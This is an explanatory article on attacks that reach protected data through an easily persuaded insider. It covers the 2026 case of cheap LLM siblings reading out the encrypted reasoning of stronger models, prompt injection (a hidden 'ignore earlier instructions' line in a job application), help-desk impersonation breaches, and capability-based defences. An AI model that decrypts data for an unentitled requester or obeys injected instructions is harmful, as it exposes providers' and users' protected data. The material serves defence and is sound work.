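# Attacks that reach protected data through a less guarded insider

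## What is an attack through a less guarded insider?

An attack through a less guarded insider reaches protected data without breaking its protection. An outsider finds a person or program that has access and is easy to persuade, then asks it for the data. Fraudsters do this to company help desks, and cryptographers have long known of attacks in which a holder of a shared key decrypts messages for an outsider. The clearest case in artificial intelligence comes from *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, in which Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) got cheap AI models to read out the encrypted reasoning of stronger models from the same provider.

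Suppose someone has a locked box from a company vault but no key. Several employees have keys that open every box in the vault. The lock is hard to force, and the vault's manager has been trained to deal with requests to open boxes, so the person takes the box to a junior employee who also has a key and asks what is inside. The employee opens boxes for people all day and, meaning no harm, unlocks this one too and reads out the contents.

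### Roles and conditions

The person carrying the box is the outsider. The colleague is a deputy, a person or program with proper access that acts on requests from others. The contents of the box are the protected store, which is data or another resource that only certain parties may read or change. Security engineers call a deputy "confused" when an outsider misleads it into using its own access for someone who lacks it. The name goes back to Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells the "nearly true story" of a compiler, a program that translates code, through which an ordinary user could overwrite a computer company's billing records.

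An attack through a less guarded insider is possible when several parties have access to the protected data, some of them are easier to persuade than others, and nothing in the request shows whether the person asking is entitled to the data.

All three tend to arise for ordinary reasons. Organisations give several people access so that work doesn't stop when one key holder falls ill. Guarding costs money and slows down service, so owners spend most on the parties they expect an attacker to approach, and may spend little on a junior employee or a cheap program. It is easier to overlook that the request doesn't identify the owner. The colleague may check carefully that the box's seal is unbroken, but a genuine seal shows only that the box came from the vault and that nobody has tampered with it. It is no evidence about the person who brought the box. If the box also carried its owner's name,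 and the colleague had to compare that name with the visitor's badge, a gullible colleague would be much less of a danger, because a plausible story would no longer be enough.

Other kinds of breach can look similar from outside but call for different remedies. A disloyal insider knowingly gives data to someone who has no right to it, for money or out of resentment, so employers respond with vetting and supervision. An outsider with a stolen password logs in under another person's name and doesn't need a deputy's agreement, so stronger login checks help. A broken lock is a flaw in the protection itself, which an engineer can repair. In the locked-box story, by contrast, the deputy is honest, its access is legitimate and the lock is sound. For a program, "honest" means only that it is doing the work its owner set it up to do. Attacks of this kind can be hard to notice, partly because a log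 would show an authorised party opening a box in the usual way.

The categories mix in practice. An outsider may talk an employee into resetting a password and then log in with the new one, so an attack on a deputy ends with a stolen password. Much social engineering, which means getting access by deceiving people without breaking technical protections, takes this form.

### Why the weakest party sets the risk

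Suppose three parties can each open a store of protected data, and an outsider makes one attempt to compromise each party. Two are well guarded, and an attempt on either succeeds with probability 0.001. An attempt on the third succeeds with probability 0.2. All three attempts fail with probability 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.8, or about 0.798, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 20.2%.

The owner of the store now has a choice about where to spend effort.

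| What the owner does | Chance that at least one attempt succeeds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.2% |
| Makes both strong parties perfect | 20.0% |
| Halves the weak party's probability, to 0.1 | 10.2% |
| Brings the weak party down to 0.001, like the others | 0.3% |
| Takes away the weak party's access | 0.2% |

Perfecting the defenses of the two strong parties might be very expensive, and it lowers the risk of a breach by a fifth of a percentage point. Removing the weak party's access lowers the risk slightly more than training that party to the others' standard, but the owner then loses the work that party did with its access.

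An outsider who knows which party is weak will target only that party. If one try succeeds with probability *p*, then at least one of *n* tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Ten tries at the weak party therefore have an 89% chance of at least one success, compared with about 1% for ten tries at one of the strong parties. The outsider would need more than 2,200 tries at a strong party to reach 89%.

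These figures assume independence, meaning that the outcome of one attempt has no bearing on the outcome of another. The assumption hardly affects the chance that at least one of the three parties gives way, which must be at least 20%, the weak party's own probability, and at most 20.2%, the sum of all three probabilities.

The chance that repeated attempts on the same party succeed depends heavily on whether the attempts are independent. A probability of 0.2 could mean that the colleague gives way at random on one occasion in five, or that one colleague in five always gives way and the other four never do. In the second case, ten visits to the same colleague succeed 20% of the time, the same as one visit. Failed attempts also change the chances of later ones. A colleague who refuses a strange request may warn the rest of the office, which lowers the outsider's chances, while an outsider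 who learns from each refusal comes back with a better story. The 89% is best read as an illustration of how fast small chances can add up, and the real figure depends on how much the two sides learn.

The three parties in the example also have the same access. If the weak party could open only unimportant boxes, its 20% would matter much less, so an owner needs to know both what each party can reach and how easily it can be compromised.

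### Encryption, language models and agents

In computer systems, the locked box is usually encrypted data. Encryption uses a secret number, the key, to turn readable text into what looks like random characters, and someone with the right key can turn them back into text. If the encryption method is sound, an outsider who gets the encrypted data but not the key can't read any of it. But basic decryption needs only the key and the encrypted text, and it gives the same result no matter who asked for it. Cryptographers use the term decryption oracle for a key holder, such as the colleague in the story, whom an outsider can induce to reveal what an encrypted message says.

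A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, and it produces an answer by predicting one token after another. Further training makes it follow requests and refuse some of them. The text that a user or another program gives the model is the prompt. Companies usually sell several sibling models at once, from large and expensive ones to small and cheap ones. According to Panfilov and colleagues, the cheaper siblings, built for low cost and speed, often lack the strict training that stops the strongest models from disclosing their hidden reasoning.

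Some providers give their customers encrypted copies of a model's reasoning to keep and send back later. These copies closely resemble the locked box. An unsigned article, *The Secrets of Model Distillation Offense and Defense*, compares such a copy to a locked keybox that the customer has to carry with every request while the provider keeps the key. In the 2026 attack, the cheap sibling model played the role of the colleague. ByteByteGo, a newsletter for software engineers, concludes that the security of a model family depends on its least protected member. This agrees with the arithmetic above, and it too holds only to the extent that the least protected member can read what the others have written.

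An AI agent is a language model that software connects to tools. The model writes a command, such as one to search a mailbox, and the software runs it and adds the result to the model's text. This repeats until the task is finished. Such an agent is a deputy because it acts on requests and may have standing access to someone's mail, files or customer records.

Outsiders have two main ways of misleading a model. In a jailbreak, the outsider directly sends the model a request worded to make it do what its developers trained it to refuse. In prompt injection, the outsider hides instructions in material the model reads as part of its work, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score a job application.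 The candidate has hidden text in the application that tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The recruiter has done nothing wrong and may never see the hidden text.

David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable" deputies. A database can keep commands separate from the data a visitor types into a form, so it never executes that data as a command. A language model has no such separation, since it receives instructions and data as one run of text and only predicts what comes next. This argument is based on how the models work and gives no estimate of how often an attack will succeed. David C accepts that developers can make injection harder, for example by clearly marking which parts of a prompt come from outside. In the calculation, such measures lower the probability that a single attempt succeeds, but they can't be relied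 on to bring it to zero.

### Where the comparison misleads

Language models differ from human colleagues in ways that mostly favour the outsider, most plainly in how many times the outsider can ask. A colleague will hear the same odd question perhaps three times before reporting it, while a program can put it to a model thousands of times. Because models normally choose among likely tokens partly at random, a request that fails once may succeed on the next try. *The Secrets of Model Distillation Offense and Defense* puts the cost of having Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheap Anthropic model, read out 10,000 pieces of encrypted reasoning at about $720, or roughly seven cents each. At that rate, a thousand tries against a model that gives way once in a thousand attempts would cost $72 and, if the tries were independent, have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Strong models cost more per request,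 but the example suggests that a 99.9% refusal rate offers limited protection against an outsider who can keep asking.

How much repetition an attack needs varies from model to model. Panfilov and colleagues used one fixed prompt for all their main tests with Haiku 4.5. With GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap model from OpenAI, they had to change the wording from one piece of reasoning to another and sample several answers for each, up to 50 according to ByteByteGo. The attack worked so readily on Haiku that repetition hardly mattered, and with Luna the attackers adapted as they went along, so neither case closely resembles repeated attempts that each have a fixed 0.2 chance of success.

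A colleague also remembers earlier requests, so a tenth request in one afternoon seems suspicious after nine refusals. A model reached through a provider's programming interface keeps no memory of earlier requests, as ByteByteGo explains. A chat appears continuous only because the customer's software resends the whole conversation with every new message. An outsider who controls that software can leave out the nine refusals, or write a false history in which the model seems to have agreed already. The failed attempts can then be traced only through records kept by whoever runs the system. David C recommends keeping such records because an attacker will probably need several tries to refine an attack, and the failures could give an early warning.

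Some differences between employees and models help the defender. A company that wants its staff to turn away strangers with boxes has to train every employee, including each new hire. A provider that improves a model can use the new version for every request at once. But until then, a wording that works on one copy of the model is likely to work on all the others.

The comparison is most misleading in suggesting that the model can leave the box shut, as an uneasy colleague could. In the 2026 case, the provider's system decrypted the reasoning and added it to the text from which the model worked. The web summary of *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* also says that the model must have access to the reasoning to use it in continuing the conversation. Training a model to refuse can therefore affect only what it writes afterwards. To keep the contents from reaching the model,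 the provider has to check who sent the request before its system decrypts anything.

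## How do outsiders get into well-protected organisations through their own staff?

Outsiders who target a large company very often go through its help desk. Employees call the desk when they forget a password or lose a phone, and an agent gives them new login credentials. The agent may be low-paid and junior, but can give a caller a working login to almost any account in the company.

Help-desk agents are easier to persuade because of the work they do. They hear requests for new passwords all day, nearly all of them genuine, so an impostor's request doesn't stand out. Employers tend to judge agents on how quickly they finish calls and how satisfied the callers are. Agents hear about it at once if they keep a real employee waiting, but may never find out that they helped an impostor. They usually can't see callers or recognise their voices, so they ask for facts such as a username, an employee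 number or a manager's name. Many colleagues know these facts, and outsiders can find them on networking sites or in data from earlier breaches.

Many companies also pay a contractor to run the desk. The contractor's agents deal with people they have never met, under rules that another company wrote. Contractors also add to the number of people with access. Archie Norman, chairman of the British retailer Marks and Spencer, told a parliamentary committee that 50,000 people worked on the company's systems, some of them contractors, and that an attacker had to be lucky with only one of them (House of Commons, *Oral evidence*, 2025).

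### From a phone call to protected data

The most detailed public account of a help-desk attack comes from a lawsuit, so it gives one side's version. Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, sued its contractor Cognizant in 2025 over a 2023 cyberattack. The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* recounts the complaint call by call.

Clorox alleges that on 11 August 2023 an outsider phoned the desk, posed as an employee and asked for a new password to the company's login service. The agent told the caller to connect to Clorox's private network first. The caller claimed not to have the password for that either, and the agent reset both. The caller then complained that multi-factor authentication wasn't working. This second check at login, such as a code on the employee's phone, is meant to stop people who have only a password, but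 the agent reset it too. In further calls the same day, the outsider got more resets and had the desk change the phone number that received login codes. According to Clorox, no agent ever verified the caller's identity.

The outsider logged in as this employee, looked around the network and picked out a second employee, who worked in IT security. The outsider then called the desk twice more and obtained resets for that employee's account, which had privileged access. Clorox says it discovered the intrusion within three hours, but it still had to take its systems offline, pause manufacturing and process orders by hand. It puts the damage at $380 million.

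Cognizant disputes its responsibility. Its spokesman Jeff DeMarrais told CRN, in *Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication*, that Clorox had hired the firm for "a narrow scope of help desk services" and had an "inept" security system of its own. *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation in March 2026 but let most of the suit go ahead. The ruling did not decide whether Clorox's account is correct. Both companies could be partly right, since Cognizant's agents may have skipped the checks and two compromised accounts were enough to stop Clorox's production.

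Even as Clorox describes them, the checks had a weak spot. From January 2023 agents were supposed to send callers to a verification tool called MyID. If the tool was unavailable, they were to ask for the caller's username and manager's name, both of which an outsider could have found with some research. A second rule seems stronger, because it required the agent to email both the employee and the employee's manager after each reset. An intruder with control of the account might have deleted the employee's copy but would have had more trouble with the manager's. Clorox alleges that no such emails went out.

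Marks and Spencer's attackers also got in by impersonating someone. Norman told the House of Commons committee that they appeared "as an individual, with their details", rather than simply turning up and asking for a new password. A third party was involved, though he didn't explain how. The attackers entered on 17 April 2025, and the company noticed them two days later. It already used two-factor authentication and had trebled its cybersecurity staff to 80 over the previous two or three years. Norman said its mix of old and new systems made it hard to seal one part off from another once somebody was inside. The company shut down many systems itself to contain the attack. This stopped online sales, which cost it roughly £10 million in profit a week. It estimated the total loss of profit at £300 million before insurance.

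In other attacks the caller pretends to be the help desk. In July 2020 hackers phoned Twitter employees, claimed to work in the company's IT department and directed them to a fake login page. Four employees gave up their login details. The hackers used these details to log in to the real system, which triggered multi-factor authentication requests, and some of the employees responded to them. *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release of New York State Department of Financial Services' Report* (Cooley, 2020) summarises the findings of the state's financial regulator, which supervised several of the firms whose accounts the hackers took over.

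Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020) reports that some of the employees whom the hackers first deceived had no access to the tools for managing users' accounts. The hackers used those employees' logins to study how the company worked, and then targeted colleagues who had that access. They went after 130 accounts, posted from 45, opened the private messages of 36 and downloaded the stored data of seven. Posts from the accounts of Barack Obama, Elon Musk and others promised to double any bitcoin that people sent, and the hackers collected more than $118,000.

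As noted earlier, a weak party matters less if it can open only unimportant boxes, but this holds only when access to them doesn't help an outsider reach the important ones. In both the Twitter and Clorox cases, an ordinary account gave the outsiders the information they needed to choose a better target.

In one telephone campaign, criminals took data from customers of Salesforce, whose software many companies use to store customer records, without using stolen passwords. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks the callers as UNC6040, says they pose as IT support and have repeatedly got into companies this way. According to SecurityWeek, the caller guides an employee to a settings page and has them approve an application that is an altered copy of a genuine Salesforce tool. The application then copies the company's data, which the criminals use for extortion.

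Of these cases, the Salesforce campaign comes closest to a pure confused deputy. The employee logged in properly, passed any multi-factor check and used a real permission to let the application in. Stronger login checks would have changed little, because the right person was logging in. At Twitter, by contrast, the hackers used deception to steal a login, and a login they couldn't reuse would have stopped them.

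In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced that criminals had paid overseas support agents to copy customers' data, intending to impersonate Coinbase to those customers. These agents were disloyal insiders rather than confused deputies, so teaching them to recognise impostors would not have helped. Limiting how many customer records each agent can open would help against both bribed and deceived agents. Data copied by a bribed agent at one company can also give a caller convincing personal details for impersonating a customer at another.

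### How much does training help?

After such attacks, companies and regulators often call for more training. Cooley drew that lesson from the Twitter case, and Twitter promised to continue its company-wide phishing exercises. Phishing means sending deceptive messages to get people to click a link or give up a password. Employers commonly train staff by sending them fake phishing emails and showing a page of advice to anyone who clicks.

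The best evidence on whether phishing training works comes from *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025), which analysed a randomised trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system in California. The hospital system assigned employees to five groups of about 3,950. Over eight months in 2023, each employee received one fake phishing email a month, drawn from a set of ten. Employees in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. In the other four groups, those who clicked saw training, which was either a page to read or an interactive exercise with questions, and either general or adapted to the email they had clicked on.

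Training reduced clicking slightly. Trained employees had 9.5% lower odds of clicking than the control group (95% confidence interval 5% to about 14%), an average absolute difference of 1.7 percentage points. The content of the email mattered far more, as the results for four of the ten emails show.

| Subject of the fake email | Control group who clicked | Trained groups who clicked |
|---|---|---|
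| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Enrolment in staff benefits | 9.0% | 6.7–7.0% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Change to vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Switching from the login story to the vacation story would have raised an attacker's click rate by much more than any of the hospital's training lowered it. Averaged over all ten emails, about 13.8% of the control group clicked, compared with 12.0% of trained employees. If an attacker wrote to 20 people and each decided independently, training would reduce the chance that at least one clicked from about 95% to about 92%.

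In the first month 9.7% of employees clicked, and by the eighth month 56% had done so at least once. Hundreds of people avoided seven emails and fell for the eighth. These results fit better with a workforce in which almost anyone will fall for a story that suits their circumstances than with one that has a few gullible employees who could be found and retrained.

This is partly because employees hardly looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Employees who finished an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those in the interactive groups who had not finished one. They may have been more careful to begin with, but Ho and colleagues point out that employees who finished the reading-only version showed no such benefit, which is some evidence that the interactive exercises taught something.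 It is unclear whether the employees who closed the page would learn as much if someone made them stay.

The hospital also required a separate security course every year. Employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months earlier. This is weaker evidence than the trial, because everyone had to take the course, so there was no untrained group to compare them with.

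*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) had earlier reached a similar conclusion. In its 15-month experiment with more than 14,000 employees of one company, this kind of training didn't make staff more resilient and could even make them more susceptible. Lain and other colleagues later interviewed 25 employees for *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) and found that the exercises had left some with misunderstandings and too much confidence, which may explain the earlier result. Ho and colleagues note that the later study did find small improvements from training. But employees who received only an email warning of consequences for further failures did just as well, so the reminder may matter more than the training content.

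None of these studies tested phone calls to a help desk. A help desk has far fewer staff than a hospital, so an employer could more easily train them in person and at length, and Ho and colleagues accept that live teaching might work better than web pages. But an employee can leave a suspicious email until later, while a caller can press for an answer and respond to each doubt. The trials are therefore weak evidence of how often a well-trained agent would resist, but they give good reason not to build a defence that fails as soon as one person makes a mistake.

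Staff vigilance was more useful for reporting attacks than for resisting them. Lain and colleagues found that employees who reported suspicious emails allowed the company to detect new phishing campaigns quickly, at an acceptable workload, and that they kept reporting over long periods. A few alert people can protect everyone else by reporting an attack that could expose the whole company if one inattentive person fell for it. Reporting would help less against a single call to one agent. But Twitter's attackers phoned several employees in stages, and an early report might have warned the ones with access to the account tools.

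### Procedures for the help desk

A good procedure requires something that a caller can't supply by talking. In the simplest one, the help-desk agent hangs up and calls the number in the employee's personnel record, so an impostor would also need control of the employee's phone. Likewise, an employee who gets a call from "IT support" can hang up and call the number in the company directory, which would have exposed the callers at Twitter and in the Salesforce campaign.

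Calling back is only as reliable as the number on file. If the desk will change that number for anyone who asks, as Clorox alleges that Cognizant's did, an impostor can change it in one call and pass the check in the next. The desk has to check requests to change a phone number at least as carefully as requests for a new password. Calling back also fails for employees who have lost their phones, who are among those most likely to need the desk.

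Many companies could also require a second person, usually the employee's manager, to approve a reset. This helps only if that person checks the request independently. Suppose an impostor has a 20% chance of fooling an agent and the same chance of fooling the manager. If the manager makes a separate check, such as walking over to the employee's desk, the chance of fooling both is 4%. If the manager approves whatever the agent sends, it stays at 20%. Clorox's fallback rule required callers to name their manager, when the help desk could have contacted the manager itself. Contacting the manager takes longer, and a nurse locked out at three in the morning might have to wait for someone to wake up.

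Limits on what one agent can do reduce the damage when a deception succeeds. In the Clorox account, the desk reset one employee's password and second login check and changed their phone number, all on the same day. If the rules had let an agent change only one of these a day, the caller would still have lacked part of what a login requires. A smaller team with stricter checks could handle requests for accounts with wide powers, such as the IT security employee's. These limits are hardest on employees who have several problems at once, such as someone back from a long leave with a new phone and a forgotten password.

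A company can also delay sensitive changes for some hours and tell the account's owner straight away, using contact details that were on file before the request. This gives the real employee time to object, whereas a delay without notice only lets the impostor in later. The right length of delay is hard to set. Clorox says it noticed its intruder in three hours, but Marks and Spencer took two days, and few employees could go that long without logging in.

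US government guidance supports several of these measures. The digital identity guidelines of NIST, the government's standards institute, don't accept answers to personal questions as a way to log in. Under the 2025 revision, people who lose access can recover an account with a code, through a contact they named in advance, or by proving their identity again. The service must notify them of the recovery. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and the FBI have warned about Scattered Spider, a hacking group that some reports link to the Clorox attack. Their advisory describes callers who get help desks to reset passwords and move the second login check to a device the callers control. It recommends multi-factor authentication that resists phishing, such as a hardware key that works only with the genuine website.

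Ho and colleagues likewise suggest that hardware keys, or password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site, may be a better use of money than training. A hardware key would probably have defeated the fake login page at Twitter. It would not have helped Clorox if an agent had been willing to register a new key for anyone who called, and it does not stop an employee who logs in properly from approving a harmful application. Salesforce customers are safer if only a few administrators can approve new applications, though other staff then have to wait for tools they need. Google Threat Intelligence Group also advises those customers to keep thorough logs and watch for unusual activity, which can limit a theft that nobody prevented.

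The main objection to all these procedures is that they lock out people who are entitled to access. After its own breach, for example, Twitter locked accounts whose passwords had recently changed, which shut out some of their owners. It also sharply reduced its employees' access to internal tools, and warned that it would be slower to answer requests for help and deal with reports of abusive posts as a result.

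The problem is worse because impostors are rare. Suppose that one caller in 10,000 is an impostor and that a strict check wrongly rejects 2% of genuine employees. The desk then turns away about 200 employees for every impostor it stops. More than 99% of callers who fail the check are genuine, so agents will be tempted to make exceptions. Agents shouldn't have the power to do so, because impostors rely on those exceptions.

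Employees who fail the check still need a way to regain access that a caller can't exploit through persuasion. Showing up in person with identification is slow but hard to fake from another country. The inconvenience is small for a few dozen administrators with wide powers, but asking 50,000 shop workers and contractors to travel to a head office would be impractical. A store manager who knows the staff by sight could confirm who they are instead. Remote contractors have no such manager nearby, so a company may have to choose between a weaker check and a longer wait for them.

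## Where had computer security met this problem before?

An outsider can mislead a program much as they can mislead a help-desk agent, and programmers faced this problem long before language models existed. The case that gave the "confused deputy" its name happened around 1977 at Tymshare, which rented out time on large shared computers. Cryptographers met their own version in the 1990s, when they studied what can go wrong if a system uses one key for two purposes.

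### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Tymshare kept its compiler in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file for debugging output, which helps programmers find mistakes. To learn which features of the programming language people used, Tymshare's engineers also had the compiler record statistics in a file called STAT in SYSX. They gave the compiler a "home files license" so that it could write to STAT, and this license let it write to any file in its own directory. The billing records were also in that directory, in a file called BILL.

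According to Hardy, a customer learned the name of the billing file and entered it as the place for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which controls access to files, to open the file for writing. The operating system opened it because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. The compiler then wrote the debugging output over the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

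Every permission that the system required was in order.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| May this customer run the compiler? | Yes |
| May customers choose where their debugging output goes? | Yes |
| May the compiler write to files in SYSX? | Yes |
| Is the billing file in SYSX? | Yes |
| May this customer write to the billing file? | No, but the system never checked |

The last check was missing because the compiler had permissions both from the customer who had started it and from Tymshare's licence. It needed the licence to write statistics and the customer's permissions to write debugging output. But a request to open a file contained only the file's name, so the compiler could not specify which permissions it was using. The operating system allowed the request because of the licence, although the compiler was acting for the customer.

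Hardy considers several obvious repairs and finds fault with each. The compiler could refuse to put debugging output in any other directory, but customers had good reasons to send it elsewhere. It could refuse names in SYSX, but someone with proper access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse the name BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and a programmer would have to change the compiler whenever the company added one. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct when its author wrote it, but became wrong when somebody else later gave the compiler the licence. To see the danger in time, that person would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

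The engineers then added a "switch hats" command, which let a program state which of its two authorities it was using. If the compiler tried to open the billing file on the customer's authority, the request would now fail. This dealt with the original case, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and the system also had permissions for things other than files. The rules for opening a file also kept growing, and the last time Hardy wrote them down, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

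### Access lists and capabilities

Unix and Windows use access-control lists to decide most requests for files. Each list belongs to a file or other resource and records who may use it and how. A program asks for the file by name, and the operating system checks whether the program, or the user running it, is on the list.

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call authority "ambient" when a program exercises it without selecting it. They compare this to a world where doors have no keys and open by themselves for anyone allowed through. The compiler was acting on a customer's request when it accessed the billing file, and the system let it in because the compiler itself had the right to enter.

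A capability is an unforgeable token that refers to one resource and grants access to it, so it replaces both the resource's name and its access list. Shapiro (2004), in *Thinking About Capabilities*, traces the term to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn. A program gets a capability by creating the resource or by receiving the capability from an existing holder. It can't make one from a file's name.

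In Hardy's reworked version, an administrator installs the compiler with a single capability, for writing to the statistics file. Customers who want debugging output choose a file they can write to and give the compiler a capability for it. The compiler writes its statistics through the administrator's capability and its debugging output through the customer's, so it no longer needs the name of either file. A customer who knows the name of the billing file can do nothing with it, because the name is only text and the customer has no capability for that file to give the compiler.

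Some of the improvement comes from giving the compiler less access. Tymshare's engineers could have achieved that much by limiting its licence to the statistics file. But a customer could then have entered that file's name and destroyed the statistics instead, and Hardy notes that this file needs protection too. In a simplified version of the story by Miller and colleagues, the compiler may write to the billing file because it has to record bills there. Less access wouldn't help in that version, since the customer misuses a permission the compiler needs. Capabilities help in both versions because the compiler has to choose which capability to use each time it writes.

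Many computer scientists thought access lists and capabilities differed only in bookkeeping. Both seem to record the same table of permissions, such as this one for a system like Tymshare's.

| | Statistics file | Billing file | Customer's file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | write | none | none |
| Customer | none | none | write |
| Accounts clerk | none | write | none |

An access-control list is a column of this table, stored with the file. A capability system stores the rows, so each program or person has a list of what they can reach.

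Miller and colleagues reply that the table leaves out how permissions change and how a program refers to a file. When the customer hands over a capability, the compiler's row gains an entry for the customer's file, and the compiler receives that entry along with the request to use it. With access lists, programs need separate names for files, and people can use a name whether or not they have permission to use the file. At Tymshare the customer supplied the name, the company supplied the permission, and the operating system combined them. The system can't combine one party's name with another's permission if naming a file always means presenting the permission to use it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later proved formally that the two kinds of system are fundamentally different.

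Critics have also said that capabilities spread out of control and that nobody can take them back. Miller and colleagues answer that in most capability systems a program can pass a capability only to programs it can already reach, so an administrator can contain the spread by limiting those connections. To make access revocable, the customer can give the compiler a capability for a small go-between program that forwards requests to the file. Switching off the go-between then ends the compiler's access to the file, even though the compiler still has its capability.

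Miller (2003), in *Notice of New Thread*, reports that the USENIX Security conference rejected *Capability Myths Demolished*. Frantz (2015), in a mailing-list reply with the same title, quotes a reader, Jerry Leichter, who liked the paper but thought that it "cheats a bit" by answering complaints with extensions to the basic model. His criticism seems fair for revocation, since Miller and colleagues accept that nobody can revoke the capability itself. But Redell had already described the go-between in 1974, and at least three systems had used it since.

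The practical drawbacks of capabilities are harder to judge. Hardy writes that his team expected capabilities to take up most of the computer's storage, but found that their systems were usually smaller than comparable ones with access lists, because capabilities replaced so many other mechanisms. He gives no measurements, and he was a senior architect at Key Logic, whose KeyKOS system used capabilities throughout. He also warns that when systems added capabilities to their old mechanisms, the combined disadvantages sometimes outweighed the gains. This matters because people with a working system to protect are unlikely to rebuild it from scratch. Partial versions exist. Unix has file descriptors, numbers that refer to files a program has already opened, and Miller and colleagues consider them nearly equivalent to capabilities. A small program with few permissions could open the customer's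 file and pass the compiler the descriptor instead of the file's name.

### What a capability leaves open

Miller and colleagues claim only that removing ambient authority makes it possible to write a deputy that outsiders can't confuse. A programmer can still get it wrong. They give the example of someone who tries every key on the ring until one opens the door. This person has separate keys but doesn't choose between them, so the door might as well open by itself. A deputy has to keep track of what each key is for, as if it had labeled the key on receiving it.

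Even a well-written deputy may act on false information. A capability identifies the file and shows that the requester had access to it, but it doesn't show that the requester understood what they were doing. Suppose an outsider persuades the accounts clerk, who has a proper capability for the billing file, that the file is an old test copy. The clerk gives the compiler that capability for its debugging output. The compiler uses each capability for its stated purpose, and the billing records are lost again. This time the clerk is the confused deputy, confused about the purpose of the request.

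Capabilities would do little for help desks, because callers who could present one for their account wouldn't need to call. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), from the software company Semgrep, recommends capabilities for AI agents, but they would also do little if an agent believes a false explanation of what its access is for.

### When two protocols share a key

Hardy's compiler used one kind of request for two jobs, and a computer that uses one cryptographic key for two jobs can run into similar trouble. The jobs are usually protocols, which are fixed exchanges of messages that let two parties prove who they are, for example, or agree on a secret.

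Suppose patients send medical records to a clinic, encrypted so that only the clinic's key can open them. The clinic also uses this key to prove its identity. Anyone in doubt sends the clinic an encrypted random number, and the clinic decrypts it and sends back the number. Each protocol is reasonable by itself, and the identity check normally reveals only numbers that the people asking already know. But an eavesdropper who has captured an encrypted medical record can use the identity check as a decryption oracle by submitting the record as if it were an encrypted number. The clinic will then send back the decrypted record.

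Kelsey, Schneier and Wagner (1998) showed in *Protocol Interactions and the Chosen Protocol Attack* that an attacker can create such a situation on purpose. The attacker designs a new protocol that is very strong by itself but uses the same key as the target protocol and produces messages that help to break it. In *Environmental Requirements for Authentication Protocols*, Canetti, Meadows and Syverson state the general result that, for any cryptographic protocol, someone can construct another that interacts with it insecurely, provided that the two share some secret information.

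The attacker also has to get people to use the new protocol. Anderson, in *Security Engineering*, imagines a future in which people approve everything with their phones. A criminal gang runs a pornographic website that asks visitors to prove their age by signing a random-looking number with the key on their phone. When a visitor arrives, the gang orders gold coins from a dealer in the visitor's name. The dealer sends transaction data for the buyer to sign, and the gang passes this data to the visitor as the number for the age check. The visitor signs it, and the gang gets the coins. The visitor is the deputy in this attack, because the gang uses the visitor's genuine key by misrepresenting what the signature is for.

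In 1997 it was unclear how much this mattered outside such stories. In a reply on a cryptography mailing list, Keromytis (1997) quotes Kelsey as admitting that he had a hard time finding a real example, though people at the workshop then told him of several. Canetti and colleagues note that the general result doesn't always produce realistic attacking protocols, but that Kelsey and his co-authors also built many realistic ones. The result did at least show that a protocol proven secure on its own may not be safe alongside others.

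### DROWN

A far larger example came to light in 2016. It involved TLS, which encrypts traffic between browsers and secure websites, and SSLv2, a 1995 predecessor that researchers broke almost immediately. By 2016 most modern programs no longer connected using SSLv2, but many servers still accepted it. According to the slides for *DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016), people thought leaving SSLv2 on was acceptable, especially for email, because poor encryption seemed better than none.

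The attack has an outsider, a victim and a deputy. The outsider records the modern TLS traffic between the victim's browser and a website but can't read it. The deputy is a server that has the same private key as the website and still accepts SSLv2. It may be the web server itself or a mail server that belongs to the same company. The outsider sends the deputy altered copies of a message from the recording, and the deputy's replies gradually reveal the secret that protects the victim's connection.

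The deputy in DROWN acts as a decryption oracle. It never outputs that secret directly, but each response gives the equivalent of a yes-or-no answer about it, and an outsider can send thousands of queries to work out the secret.

Aviram and colleagues carried out the attack in under eight hours on computers rented for $440. An attacker could expect to decrypt only about one in a thousand recorded connections that used RSA, a common method of exchanging the secret, but a single connection could contain a password. The victim's browser never used SSLv2, and the attack worked even if the website had switched SSLv2 off, as long as another server accepted it with the same key.

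The researchers scanned the internet in January and February 2016 to count the exposed servers. In the table, the share exposed only through a reused key is the researchers' total minus the share of servers that accepted SSLv2 themselves. Servers use port 25 to pass email to one another, and port 465 is one of the ports they use to accept email from users.

| Type of server | Accepted SSLv2 itself | Exposed only through a reused key | Exposed in all |
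|---|---|---|---|
| Web (HTTPS) | 17% | 16% | 33% |
| Web, with a certificate that browsers trust | 10% | 12% | 22% |
| Email, port 25 | 28% | 22% | 50% |
| Email, port 465 | 8% | 32% | 40% |

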